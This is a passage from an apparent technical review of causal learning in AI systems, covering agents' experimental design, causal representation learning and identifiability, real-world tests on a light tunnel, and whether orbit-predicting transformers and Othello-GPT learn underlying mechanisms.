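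In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received experimental results for every candidate cause. It identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when the experiments held the other variables fixed, but in only 9 of the same 15 when those variables were left free. The model could have requested more experiments in either case. It usually drew the right conclusion from suitable evidence, but often failed to detect that the evidence was unsuitable. Fifteen systems are too few to establish the size of the difference.

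Liu and colleagues then traced the errors in 3,802 episodes to the stage where each investigation went wrong. They attribute 94.4% of the errors to experimental design. In most of these cases, the agent never tested a candidate or tested it without holding the others fixed. Few errors arose after the agent had adequate experimental evidence.

That percentage depends heavily on what counts as evidence. These systems have no hidden variables, so a suitable regression on ordinary records can also identify the direct causes. Agents had often bought enough records for this but had not run the regression. When the researchers gave them credit for having that evidence, the share of errors due to experimental design fell to 31.3%, and 65% of errors were counted as failures to draw an answer from evidence the agents already had. This is the most generous way to count, since it assumes an analysis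 that the agents never performed. Most of the errors also came from a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results therefore show that agents failed to construct the right comparison, whether by experiment or by analysis, but do not establish that choosing experiments is the main weakness of current models.

With 125 times the budget, the agent found exactly the right causes in 78% of systems, up from 17%. But it mostly tested more candidates in the same inadequate way, and it ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of episodes.

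A written five-step procedure led three models that had never run controlled experiments to run between 2.7 and 4.5 per episode. They then found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of systems. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and identified the causes correctly in every system. In a version of the task where effects could follow curves, similar advice raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's typical number of controlled experiments from 0 to 9 and halved its error in estimating those curves. Weaker models with advice still did worse than stronger models without it.

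## The view that causal variables must be recovered by design

The agents that experimented on crystals and greenhouses were given a list of variables before they started. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) point out that most work on causality assumes the variables have already been chosen, whereas a system that learns from images, sound or text must find both the variables and the causal links between them. Causal representation learning tries to recover both from raw data. Its supporters doubt that ordinary training will do this unaided, so they build assumptions about causal structure into the learning method. The theorem about robust agents gives them a reason to try this but doesn't provide a method.

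### Pixels and the things they show

A pixel is rarely a causal variable. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of a robot finger that moves and makes a cube fall. Only a few things in the scene change, but many pixels do. If only the lighting changes, every pixel may change even though the finger and the cube stay still. Painting over pixels in the picture would not move the cube.

The usual assumption is that a small number of hidden variables S₁, …, Sₙ produce the image X through some unknown function:

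X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ).

G is called the mixing function because each pixel typically depends on several hidden variables. A learner sees only X, so it has to undo G and also work out how the hidden variables affect one another.

There is no single correct list of variables, just as there is no single correct description of a patient for both the doctor and the physiologist. Schölkopf and colleagues say the right level of detail depends on the task and on which interventions the data include. A learner also shouldn't look only for statistically independent variables, because a useful representation would treat forks and knives as separate things even though they tend to appear together.

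Schölkopf and colleagues suggest putting a structural causal model in the middle of a neural network. An encoder turns the image into a few independent noise terms, a set of structural equations turns those into causal variables, and a decoder turns the variables back into an image. The network learns to reproduce the original image, but many sets of variables allow perfect reproduction, so the method also needs some way to favor the causal ones.

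Adding a few examples with interventions to ordinary training data may not be enough for a model to recover causal variables. In *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) trained a network to recognise a cause and its effect from 39,600 ordinary examples and 400 with an intervention on the effect. The network recognised the cause with 99.97% accuracy on ordinary data but 58.56% under the intervention.

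### Independent mechanisms and sparse change

The main assumption behind this programme is the principle of independent causal mechanisms, where a mechanism is the probability distribution of a variable given its direct causes. Under this principle, changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others.

The clinic shows why this could help a learner. When the milder strain spread, only one factor of the causal model changed, the share of severe cases, which dropped from 50% to 10%. Now suppose someone had described the same records in the opposite order, starting with recovery:

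| | Before the milder strain | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who recover | 74% | 87% |
| Share of recovered patients who had treatment | 43% | 16% |
| Share of treated, recovered patients who were severe | 85% | 39% |

This description fits the records equally well at any one time, but a single change in the world alters every part of it. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore propose the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few factors of the causal model. A learner with data from before and after a change can then select the variables and arrows for which the fewest factors change.

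Their example uses weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but altitude affects temperature in about the same way in both countries. The probability of a temperature given an altitude therefore carries over from one country to the other, while the probability of an altitude given a temperature does not.

Some indirect evidence supports the principle. If mechanisms carry no information about one another, extra examples of a cause without the corresponding effects should not help a system predict the effect, but extra examples of an effect could help it predict the cause. Schölkopf and colleagues cite experiments consistent with this. However, sparse change is only a tendency. A war or a financial crisis can alter many mechanisms at once, and a learner designed to assume that only one changes could settle on the wrong variables.

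### Two lamps and two sensors

A small example shows why a learner needs data from before and after a change. Two hidden lamps flicker independently. Let S₁ and S₂ be the deviation of each lamp from its average brightness, scaled so that both follow a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Two sensors each pick up light from both lamps:

X₁ = 2S₁ + S₂

X₂ = S₁ + 2S₂.

A lamp's mixing column lists how strongly each sensor responds to that lamp. It is (2, 1) for lamp 1 and (1, 2) for lamp 2. Each sensor's readings have a variance of 2² + 1² = 5, and the covariance between the sensors is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. Because the readings are Gaussian with mean zero, we can learn nothing from them beyond these variances and this covariance, however many readings we take.

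Now define two other variables:

Z₁ = 0.6S₁ + 0.8S₂

Z₂ = −0.8S₁ + 0.6S₂.

This is a rotation of the original pair. Z₁ and Z₂ are also independent standard Gaussians, and the sensors' readings are equal to

X₁ = 2Z₁ − Z₂

X₂ = 2.2Z₁ + 0.4Z₂.

The variances are again 5 and 5, and the covariance is again 4. A learner that settled on Z₁ and Z₂ would reproduce the readings perfectly, yet neither variable corresponds to a lamp. Every other angle of rotation gives another pair that fits just as well. In matrix form, if B holds the mixing columns and R is a rotation, then

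BBᵀ = (BRᵀ)(BRᵀ)ᵀ,

and the data reveal only this product.

With linear mixing, the problem arises only for Gaussian variables, and the standard method of independent component analysis can separate independent sources that are not Gaussian. The problem arises for every distribution if the mixing can be nonlinear. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that any set of two or more independent continuous variables has infinitely many alternatives that have the same distribution and fit the same observations, but in which every new variable depends on every original one. One can build such an alternative by stretching each variable until it is Gaussian, rotating the result and undoing the stretch.

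They also trained more than 12,000 networks to see how much this matters in practice. They used six methods meant to separate the factors behind an image, such as an object's shape and position. They ran each method at six settings, with 50 random starting points for each setting, on each of seven sets of images. The random start and the setting seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also could not find a way to pick out the good networks without knowing the true factors.

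The theorem does not rule out success on real data, as Locatello and colleagues acknowledge. Real images may have structure that a method can exploit, but the method has to favour solutions with that structure, and the data have to contain it.

### What an intervention reveals

Suppose that somebody makes lamp 1 flicker more, so the variance of S₁ rises from 1 to 4, and leaves lamp 2 alone. The sensors' readings change as follows:

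| | Variance of sensor 1 | Covariance | Variance of sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| After | 17 | 10 | 8 |
| Difference | 12 | 6 | 3 |

The differences are 3 times 4, 2 and 1, and those are the products of the entries in lamp 1's mixing column: 2 × 2, 2 × 1 and 1 × 1. In general,

covariance after − covariance before = (4 − 1) × b₁b₁ᵀ,

where b₁ is lamp 1's column and b₁b₁ᵀ, its outer product with itself, is the table of those products. The learner can therefore read off the column as (2, 1) or (−2, −1). It cannot tell which, because turning a variable upside down and reversing its column produces the same data. If it did not know how much the variance had risen, it would learn only that sensor 1 responds twice as strongly as sensor 2.

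Subtracting lamp 1's contribution from the original figures leaves 1, 2 and 4, so lamp 2's column is (1, 2), again up to sign. One intervention is therefore enough to determine both columns in this small case.

The rotated variables no longer explain the data equally well. If Z₁ and Z₂ were the real causes, the intervention would have raised their variances to 2.08 and 2.92 and made them correlated, with a covariance of −1.44. This is possible, but it would require several things to have changed at once. The learner can rule it out only by assuming that the intervention affected a single variable.

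### When one hidden variable affects another

The lamps had no causal connection. Suppose a circuit now makes lamp 2 follow lamp 1, so that S₂ = S₁ + N, where N is lamp 2's own independent flicker. Substituting this into the sensor equations gives

X₁ = 3S₁ + N

X₂ = 3S₁ + 2N.

Making lamp 1 flicker more changes the covariance in a way that reveals the column (3, 3), which is lamp 1's total effect on the sensors, including its effect through lamp 2. Increasing lamp 2's own flicker reveals (1, 2). A learner could conclude that the hidden variables are S₁ and N, with no arrow between them. That account fits the original readings and both interventions, although N is not a lamp's brightness.

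These were soft interventions, which alter a variable's mechanism without cutting it off from its causes. A hard intervention replaces the mechanism entirely, as do(X = x) does. If someone disconnects lamp 2 from the circuit and lets it flicker by itself, S₁ and S₂ become independent, so S₁ and S₂ − S₁ become correlated. The learner can now reject the account without an arrow, because it implies that a hard intervention on the second variable made it depend on the first, which a hard intervention cannot do.

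*Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) proves that a general version of this problem arises with purely observational data. If one hidden variable affects another and the mixing can be any smooth function, some other choice of variables makes the two look independent and removes the causal arrow between them. The paper's method still tended to recover the right structure in experiments, so the existence of misleading solutions may not mean that a network will learn them.

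### What each kind of data can identify

Researchers have proved many results showing that a given kind of data identifies the hidden variables up to a given ambiguity. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish two standards in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*. Under component-wise identifiability, each learned variable corresponds to exactly one true variable, though perhaps in a different order and on a different scale. Under block identifiability, a group of learned variables corresponds to a group of true ones, but the learner may mix the variables within a group. For example, a group might contain a cup's position and orientation without separating them.

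*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) and *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) review most of the results below. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) uses real equipment to test the methods in the rows on paired observations and on time. All the results assume unlimited data, and most have further technical conditions.

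| Data | Mixing | What the data identify |
|---|---|---|
| Paired observations that share some hidden variables | Nonlinear | The shared variables, as a block |
| One hard intervention on each variable | Linear | Each variable up to order and scale, and the whole graph |
| One soft intervention on each variable | Linear | Each variable mixed with its direct and indirect causes, and which variables are upstream of which |
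| Ordinary records and two different hard interventions on each variable | Nonlinear | Each variable up to order and a change of scale, and the whole graph |
| Hard interventions on several unknown variables at once | Linear | Each variable up to order and scale, and the whole graph |
| Environments that differ in unknown ways | Nonlinear | Each variable mixed with certain of its parents, and the whole graph |
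| A sequence in time, with a record of which variable each intervention changed | Nonlinear | The part of each variable that the interventions affect |

Weaker data or a more flexible mixing function generally leaves more ambiguity. According to Chen, Liu and Wang, observational data alone can sometimes reveal the causal order of groups of variables but not separate the variables within each group.

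It matters whether the learner has to know which variable each intervention targets, because a biologist who gives cells a drug may not know which hidden variable it changes. Ng and colleagues show that if each experiment changes one variable, knowing only which experiments share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets themselves, apart from the variables' names.

Their own result avoids this requirement and covers environments in which any number of mechanisms change in unknown ways while the graph stays the same. They assume each hidden variable equals some function of its parents plus Gaussian noise. The learner can then recover the whole graph, but it may confuse a variable with any parent that also directly affects all of the variable's children. In the lamp example, lamp 2 has no children among the hidden variables, so the learner could mistake a mixture of the two lamps for lamp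 2. If lamp 2 also controlled a fan that lamp 1 did not directly affect, the learner would not make this mistake.

Recovering causal variables this way requires varied environments. For two linked variables, one of the conditions alone requires six environments whose mechanisms differ in sufficiently unrelated ways, and more are needed as variables and links are added. Environments that differ only in the amount of noise would not qualify.

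Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* that many of these settings rest on one idea, that some feature of the hidden variables stays the same across related sets of data. Invariant risk minimisation uses a similar idea without trying to recover a graph.

### Few environments and limited samples

If each environment changes only one hidden variable, a learner needs at least about as many environments as variables. For thousands of processes in a cell, that means thousands of environments. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove in *Beyond identifiability* that far fewer suffice if each environment changes several variables, and they work out how the errors depend on the number of samples.

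Their method uses interventions that hold variables constant. Suppose three hidden variables, A, B and C, affect many sensors through linear mixing. If an intervention holds A constant, the readings vary only along the mixing columns for B and C, so they lie in a plane. If another intervention holds B constant, the readings lie in the plane for A and C. The two planes meet in a line, which gives C's mixing column up to scale.

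For this to work, every pair of variables needs one environment that holds the first constant but not the second, and another that does the reverse. There are 252 ways to choose five environments out of ten, so if each variable is held constant in a different set of five, ten environments and some ordinary records are enough for 252 variables. The overlaps between the planes show which variables each environment holds constant, so this information does not have to be supplied in advance. In general, the number of environments needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of variables. No method could need fundamentally fewer, even if the variables were observed and every target were known.

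Once the learner has the mixing columns, it can compute the hidden variables from the readings. It then finds the graph by comparing two sets of ordinary records. Each variable's own noise changes from one set to the other, by a factor that differs for each variable.

With n samples, p sensors and at most r variables left free in any environment, the typical error in a mixing column is at most proportional to

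√( r log(pn) / n ).

Four times as much data therefore roughly halves the error. An earlier guarantee, for interventions on one variable at a time, required sixteen times as much data for the same improvement. The learner recovers the exact graph, with high probability, if every arrow is stronger than a threshold proportional to d√(log(pn)/n), where d is the number of hidden variables. With twice as many hidden variables, detecting an arrow of the same strength takes about four times as much data. The theorem doesn't give the constants in these formulas, so an experimenter can't use it to calculate how many samples to collect.

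The result also assumes linear mixing and sensors that add no noise. With noisy sensors, the readings would not lie exactly in a plane, and the method would have to separate real variation from noise. Chen, Liu and Wang's method doesn't need interventions that hold variables constant, but it requires at least as many environments as variables. It also assumes that at most one of the hidden noise terms is Gaussian, and it leaves the same confusion with certain parents that Ng and colleagues found.

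### A test with real light

Researchers usually test these methods on data they have simulated to fit their own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge instead used a light tunnel, a computer-controlled box that Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann built to test learning algorithms and described in *The Causal Chambers* (2024). A light source with red, green and blue LEDs sits at one end. The light passes through two polarising filters, which motors can rotate, and reaches a camera at the other end. Other sensors measure the light at several points, the current the light source draws and the angles of the filters.

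The hidden variables are the brightness of the three LED colours and the angles of the two filters. The experimenters set all five, so they know the correct values. Image brightness is roughly proportional to LED brightness, and the filters dim the light by a factor that depends on the squared cosine of the angle between them. Reflections from the frames show the angle of each filter separately. A network trained with the correct values could reliably read all five variables from new images, so the images contain the necessary information.

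The computer generated the five settings from an artificial causal graph. The test therefore shows whether a method can handle a real mixing function, but not whether the method's assumptions about hidden causes hold in nature.

Gamella, Bing and Runge tried one method from each of three families. They also ran each method on a simulated version of the tunnel that produced similar images without noise.

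The contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues learns by comparing ordinary data with data from interventions on single variables. It received 10,000 images from each of six environments, one without interventions and one for each variable. CITRIS, a method for sequences, received a record of which variable the computer had intervened on at each step. The results for these two methods were as follows:

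| Method and measure | Real tunnel | Simulated tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: correlation of learned with true variables (best: 1) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive: errors in the graph (best: 0) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: fit of learned variables to their own true variables (best: 1) | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: highest fit to a different variable (best: 0) | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method recovered most of the structure in the simulation and almost none in the real tunnel, where it also produced very different graphs from different random starting points. Since noise was the main difference between the simulation and the tunnel, Gamella, Bing and Runge conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise. The LEDs flicker 2,000 times a second, the sensors add errors, and the filters alter the relative strength of both disturbances. The method assumes that the same settings always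 produce the same image, and it has to detect small differences between environments, which noise can obscure.

CITRIS failed on both versions, so noise cannot fully explain the failure. CITRIS has many parts that interact during training, and the researchers suspect that a failure in one part spreads to the others, but they could not establish the cause. They also left out a step that the method's inventors used to choose among trained networks, because that step requires the true values of the hidden variables.

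The remaining method looks for what different kinds of observation have in common. When it compared the images with the current and the readings of the first two light sensors, it recovered the three colours. When it compared the images with the readings of a filter's angle sensor, it failed to recover the angle, although the sensor measures that angle almost directly. The part of the network that processed the sensor readings had learned the angle, but the part that processed the images had not. The method's results on the simulated tunnel were about the same.

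The published abstract states that all three methods failed to recover the hidden variables. A revised version states that they did not consistently recover them. The change is fair because one method did recover the colours. The revision also corrects an error about how the researchers had scored the last method.

A correct theorem can still be of little use if the data violate its assumptions or if training does not find the solution it describes. The contrastive method's results are evidence of violated assumptions, but the researchers could not separate the two explanations for the other two methods. A simple coding error is unlikely, because they searched over many training settings, reproduced the original papers' simulated results and consulted some of the inventors. However, three methods, chosen partly because working code was available, cannot represent a whole field. Success on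 this test would also be less informative than failure, because a method that could handle five variables in a box might not handle a scene as complex as a street.

Later papers report better results on other data. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) recovers the exact graph of four hidden variables from 10,000 simulated images of balls on a tray and a seesaw, but each image has only 256 black or white pixels. *CausalVerse* (2025) provides more realistic simulated scenes, such as a ball on a slope with seven hidden variables. Li and colleagues used this benchmark to compare training objectives, including reconstructing the image and predicting a hidden part of it. They found that the benefit of a causal constraint depended strongly on the objective, which identifiability theorems barely cover.

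Most real datasets do not record the true hidden variables, so researchers have to judge a method indirectly. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) reports that its method predicted people's movements at an unfamiliar walking speed better than the alternatives did, and predicted humidity best in five of eight countries. These results are useful, but they do not show that the learned variables are the causal ones.

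### Networks trained on simulated causal models

Another designed approach trains a network on a very large number of artificial causal models. For each one, a computer draws a random graph and random mechanisms, generates a table of records and works out what some intervention would do. The network learns to predict the effect of the intervention from the table. A user can then give the trained network a table from a real system and get an answer without retraining it. Do-PFN and CausalPFN, both from 2025, work this way.

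The causal hierarchy theorem still applies to such a network. Given a table that fits several causal models, the best it can do is average their predictions, weighted by how often each model would have produced that table in the simulations. Suppose that the valve affects the pressure in half of the simulated plants, and the pressure affects the valve in the other half. Closing the valve gives a 20% chance of high pressure in the first case and 50% in the second, so an ideal network would predict 35%. For the same table, it would predict 23% if the valve affected the pressure in nine tenths of the simulated plants, so the network's causal knowledge about the valve comes from the person who designed the simulations.

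The simulations can also contain more useful assumptions. CausalPFN's training excludes hidden confounders, so its answers depend on the real data having none. Do-PFN trains on many kinds of graphs and does not require the user to supply one, but the real system must still resemble the simulated ones.

With suitable assumptions about the mechanisms, one can infer which of two variables causes the other from data on those two alone. If Y is a curved function of X plus independent noise, the spread of Y around the curve is the same for every value of X. If one instead models X as a function of Y, the spread of X around the curve typically varies with Y. Schölkopf and colleagues note that this asymmetry exists except in special cases, such as a straight line with Gaussian variables and noise. The valve log has only two yes-or-no variables, so it has no such curve.

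*CDFM* (2026) describes a network trained entirely on simulated mechanisms to infer causal graphs. The network performed well on measurements from the light tunnel and on 95 pairs of real variables in which the cause is known. This is some evidence that the simulations resemble real systems.

*CIDER-FM* (2026) extends the approach to tables that combine records and experiments. In one light-tunnel task, the network has to predict how changing the red light affects a sensor behind the filters, without being given the filters' angles. It receives 192 measurements, which can include data from experiments on the green and blue lights but not on the red one.

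In these tests, both networks receive a table with a column for each measured variable, so they do not have to recover the variables from images, which the earlier methods failed to do. A user who had only the camera images would first need another method to recover the colours and angles.

### What a decision-maker would still have to learn

Most theorems that guarantee recovery of the hidden variables and their graph do not determine the variables' names, scales or signs. A clinic might learn from scans that its patients differ in some hidden variable, without knowing that the variable is severity or whether a higher value means a worse case. It could usually find out by checking the variable's values for a few patients whose condition the doctors already know.

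Small errors in the variables themselves can do more damage. Imagine that the clinic no longer has a record of severity and adjusts for a label that a network has inferred from scans. If the network labels 95% of patients correctly, and its errors have nothing to do with treatment or recovery, the adjusted recovery rates are as follows:

| Label used for adjustment | Everyone treated | No one treated |
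|---|---|---|
| True severity | 77.5% | 65.0% |
| Inferred label, 95% correct | 72.0% | 72.9% |
| Inferred label, 80% correct | 65.9% | 81.6% |

Even the better label makes a helpful treatment look slightly harmful. The doctors treated few mild cases, so a few severe patients mislabelled as mild make up a large part of the treated patients who appear mild. A score such as 95% accuracy, or a high correlation with the true variable, therefore does not show that a learned variable is good enough for a decision.

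*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) proposes treating learned variables as imperfect measurements of the true ones, just as a thermometer reading is a measurement of temperature. One would then judge a representation by whether it gives the right answer to a particular causal question, so some ambiguity is harmless. Swapping the names "severe" and "mild" would not change the adjusted rates, and a block that mixed several causes of recovery could be adequate if the clinic only needed to adjust for all of them together.

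The decision-maker also has to know what the available actions do to the hidden variables. Knowing that inflammation slows recovery does not reveal whether a new drug reduces inflammation. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, work out in general when two models that agree about every condition in the data must also agree about a new one. For example, if two drugs shift the hidden variables by fixed amounts and their effects add up, data on each drug alone can determine what both would do together. Those data would still provide no information about a third drug whose effect on the hidden variables nobody has observed.

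Finally, a causal graph does not specify how good each outcome is. The clinic's best policy also reversed depending on the share of severe cases, so even a system with the correct graph and recovery rates would need that share to choose the best policy.

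## Whether accurate prediction shows that the mechanism was learned

Supporters of all four views can agree that records alone, without assumptions about how they arose, do not determine what an intervention would do, and that experiments, explanations or assumptions built into a method can supply what the records lack. They can also agree that an agent that handled every relevant change well would have to encode the information that a causal model contains. They disagree about what a system's success proves about what it has learned, whether a system can recognise which context it is in, and whether causal structure leads to better decisions.

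Accurate prediction proves little about whether a model learned the mechanism if several mechanisms would predict equally well. For example, Kepler could predict the planets' positions precisely by describing their orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Newton later derived the ellipses from laws of force and motion that apply far beyond orbits. Someone who knows only the ellipse can predict where Mars will be next year, but not where it would go if something knocked it off course.

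### A transformer that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the Newtonian mechanics behind them. They simulated planets orbiting suns and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million of these sequences to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

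To find out what the network had learned, the researchers used a test they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some answers when the data allow several. They invented a small task whose answers depend only on the true state of the system, trained the network a little further on a few examples (fine-tuning), and recorded its answers on other inputs. They repeated this with many such tasks and compared the answers.

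A simpler test in the same paper shows the logic. A counter starts at the first of five positions on a line and can move left, move right or stay. The sequences "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both end at position three. Suppose an invented task labels each position 0 or 1 at random, and the examples don't include position three. The examples then don't determine that position's label, but a network that keeps track of position should give both sequences the same one. It should also often give different labels to sequences that end at different positions. Without this second requirement, a network could pass by always answering 0.

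Each property has its own score, and a perfect score is 1. A transformer scored 0.48 on the first property and 0.68 on the second, while an LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both networks had learned to predict legal moves on the line without error.

For an orbit, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the orbit transformer on 100 invented tasks of this kind. The fine-tuned model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

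The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r. They then ran a computer search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five left out distance. When they ran the same search on the predictions of a comparison model given the true state, it returned Newton's law every time.

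The strange formulas do not show that the network uses such laws, because a search of this kind returns a formula even if the predictions follow no simple rule. The comparison also put the transformer at a disadvantage, since it had only positions to work from. A planet's path around a much heavier sun reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, although the force on it depends on that mass. This could explain some of the errors, but not why distance is missing from the formulas.

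### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to the way the network received its data. The original experiment divided each axis into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a random starting code, so the codes of neighbouring bins were initially no more alike than those of distant ones. Training only partly corrected this. The best linear readout of the trained codes accounted for 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network that represents positions this poorly can't accurately calculate distances or a force that depends on them. In smaller experiments, the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to represent positions equally well when the number of bins doubled.

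Liu and colleagues therefore fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so that the network would learn to tolerate small errors in its own earlier predictions. With these changes it predicted orbits better than the networks that used bins, but what it had learned looked like Kepler's ellipses. Whether it learned ellipses or forces turned out to depend on how many past positions it could see. (Researchers call this its context length, which has nothing to do with context in the sense of an agent's situation.)

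Newton's method needs only two positions. Without gravity, a planet would repeat its last displacement. Gravity adds an acceleration *a*, so over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + *a* × (Δt)².

With the sun at the origin, a planet's acceleration points towards it and equals GM/r², where G is the gravitational constant, M is the sun's mass and r is the planet's distance from the sun. Suppose that GM = 1, the time between positions is 0.2, and a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Without gravity, it would next move to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it 0.04 to the left, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. Two positions are enough here because every simulated sun has the same mass. If the masses varied, the network would need at least three positions to calculate the strength of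 the pull.

To see which method the network had learned, Liu and colleagues tried to read forces and the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activations, using linear functions. A score of 1 is a perfect fit:

| | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Forces | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Dimensions of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given more positions predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Anyone who chose between the networks by prediction error would therefore have picked the one that fits ellipses, even though an ordinary transformer could learn the mechanism. The researchers got a network to compute forces by limiting its input, and they knew to do so because they already knew the physics. Language models can show a similar gap between prediction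 and mechanism. In CausaLab, for example, GPT-5.2-high predicted crystal frequencies well but missed most of the causal graph.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network must learn the mechanism to handle conditions far outside its training data. If a collision pushed a planet onto a new orbit, a network that calculates forces would need two positions from after the collision to predict the planet's path, whereas one that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would keep using points from the old orbit.

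Fine-tuning may also damage what it is supposed to measure. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear readout to its activations. In solar systems outside the training range, the readout's correlation with the inverse-square pattern was above 0.90. After fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.05. The fine-tuned network had discarded speed and distance in its later layers and relied on constant quantities such as mass. Fine-tuning could also hide a failure to learn, since fine-tuned networks scored well on a supernova simulation that the original networks had failed to learn.

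These results are compatible with the original ones, because a network may contain readable information about forces and still not use it when learning a new task. The fine-tuning test is more relevant for adapting the network, and the readout is more relevant for finding out what the original training produced.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence that a network can learn the process behind its data comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore does not directly show each disc's current colour.

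In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. It never saw a board or the rules. After training, its top-rated move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it had not memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began on C5, one of the four possible opening squares. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

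They then trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts the state of each square from Othello-GPT's activations. At the best layer, the probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. This shows that the activations contain information about the state of the board, but Othello-GPT might still predict moves without using it.

To find out, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's reading of one square changed, let the rest of the network run, and compared the predicted moves with those that would be legal on the edited board. Suppose a row contains a black disc, then a white disc, then an empty square. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the edit turns the white disc black, there is nothing left to trap in that row, so the move should disappear from the predictions unless it is legal along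 another line.

Across 1,000 edits, the network averaged 0.12 errors per board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it left out. The unedited predictions would have averaged 2.68. On boards that no legal game can produce, for which the network cannot have memorised the right moves, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. This intervention on the network's internal state satisfies much of the demanding sense of "capture", in which changing an internal state changes the output as the true model implies.

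Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description of the internal board. Li and colleagues had needed a nonlinear probe because they asked whether each disc was black or white. When Nanda and colleagues asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly. They could also change a square on the internal board by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, with 0.10 errors per board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report that seven other language models, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral, also learned the board layout when trained on Othello.

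Later work disputes how the network uses its internal board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates this board and then works out the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. It may have a shortcut for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the internal board still changed the network's predictions late in the game, so it seems to use both the board and the shortcut.

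The network may compute the board state using many local rules instead of one general procedure. For example, one neuron helps to mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, but the same rule does not apply elsewhere on the board. Vafa and colleagues see such evidence as support for their conclusion that networks rely on collections of heuristics. When they fine-tuned a network to reproduce the board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. It had been trained to find legal moves and had recovered enough of the board to do that.

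Training data also made a large difference. Li and colleagues trained a version on championship games, and its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a 2024 finding that this version could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. The version trained on random games treated identical boards as the same. But Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gave to illegal moves rose during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

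Random games are unusually good data for learning a mechanism. They cover many different positions, no player's strategy influences the moves, and the list of moves fully determines the board. Othello-GPT therefore shows that prediction can produce an internal model when nothing important is hidden, but it does not test the clinic case, where an unrecorded cause influences both action and outcome.

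### What each kind of evidence can establish

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply Pearl's ladder to claims about a network's internals. Their main point is that evidence from one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. In the case of Othello-GPT:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode the board | The activations contain information about the board | Whether the network uses that information |
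| Editing the board changes the moves | The edited activations affect the output in the positions tested | Whether the network could also find the moves another way |
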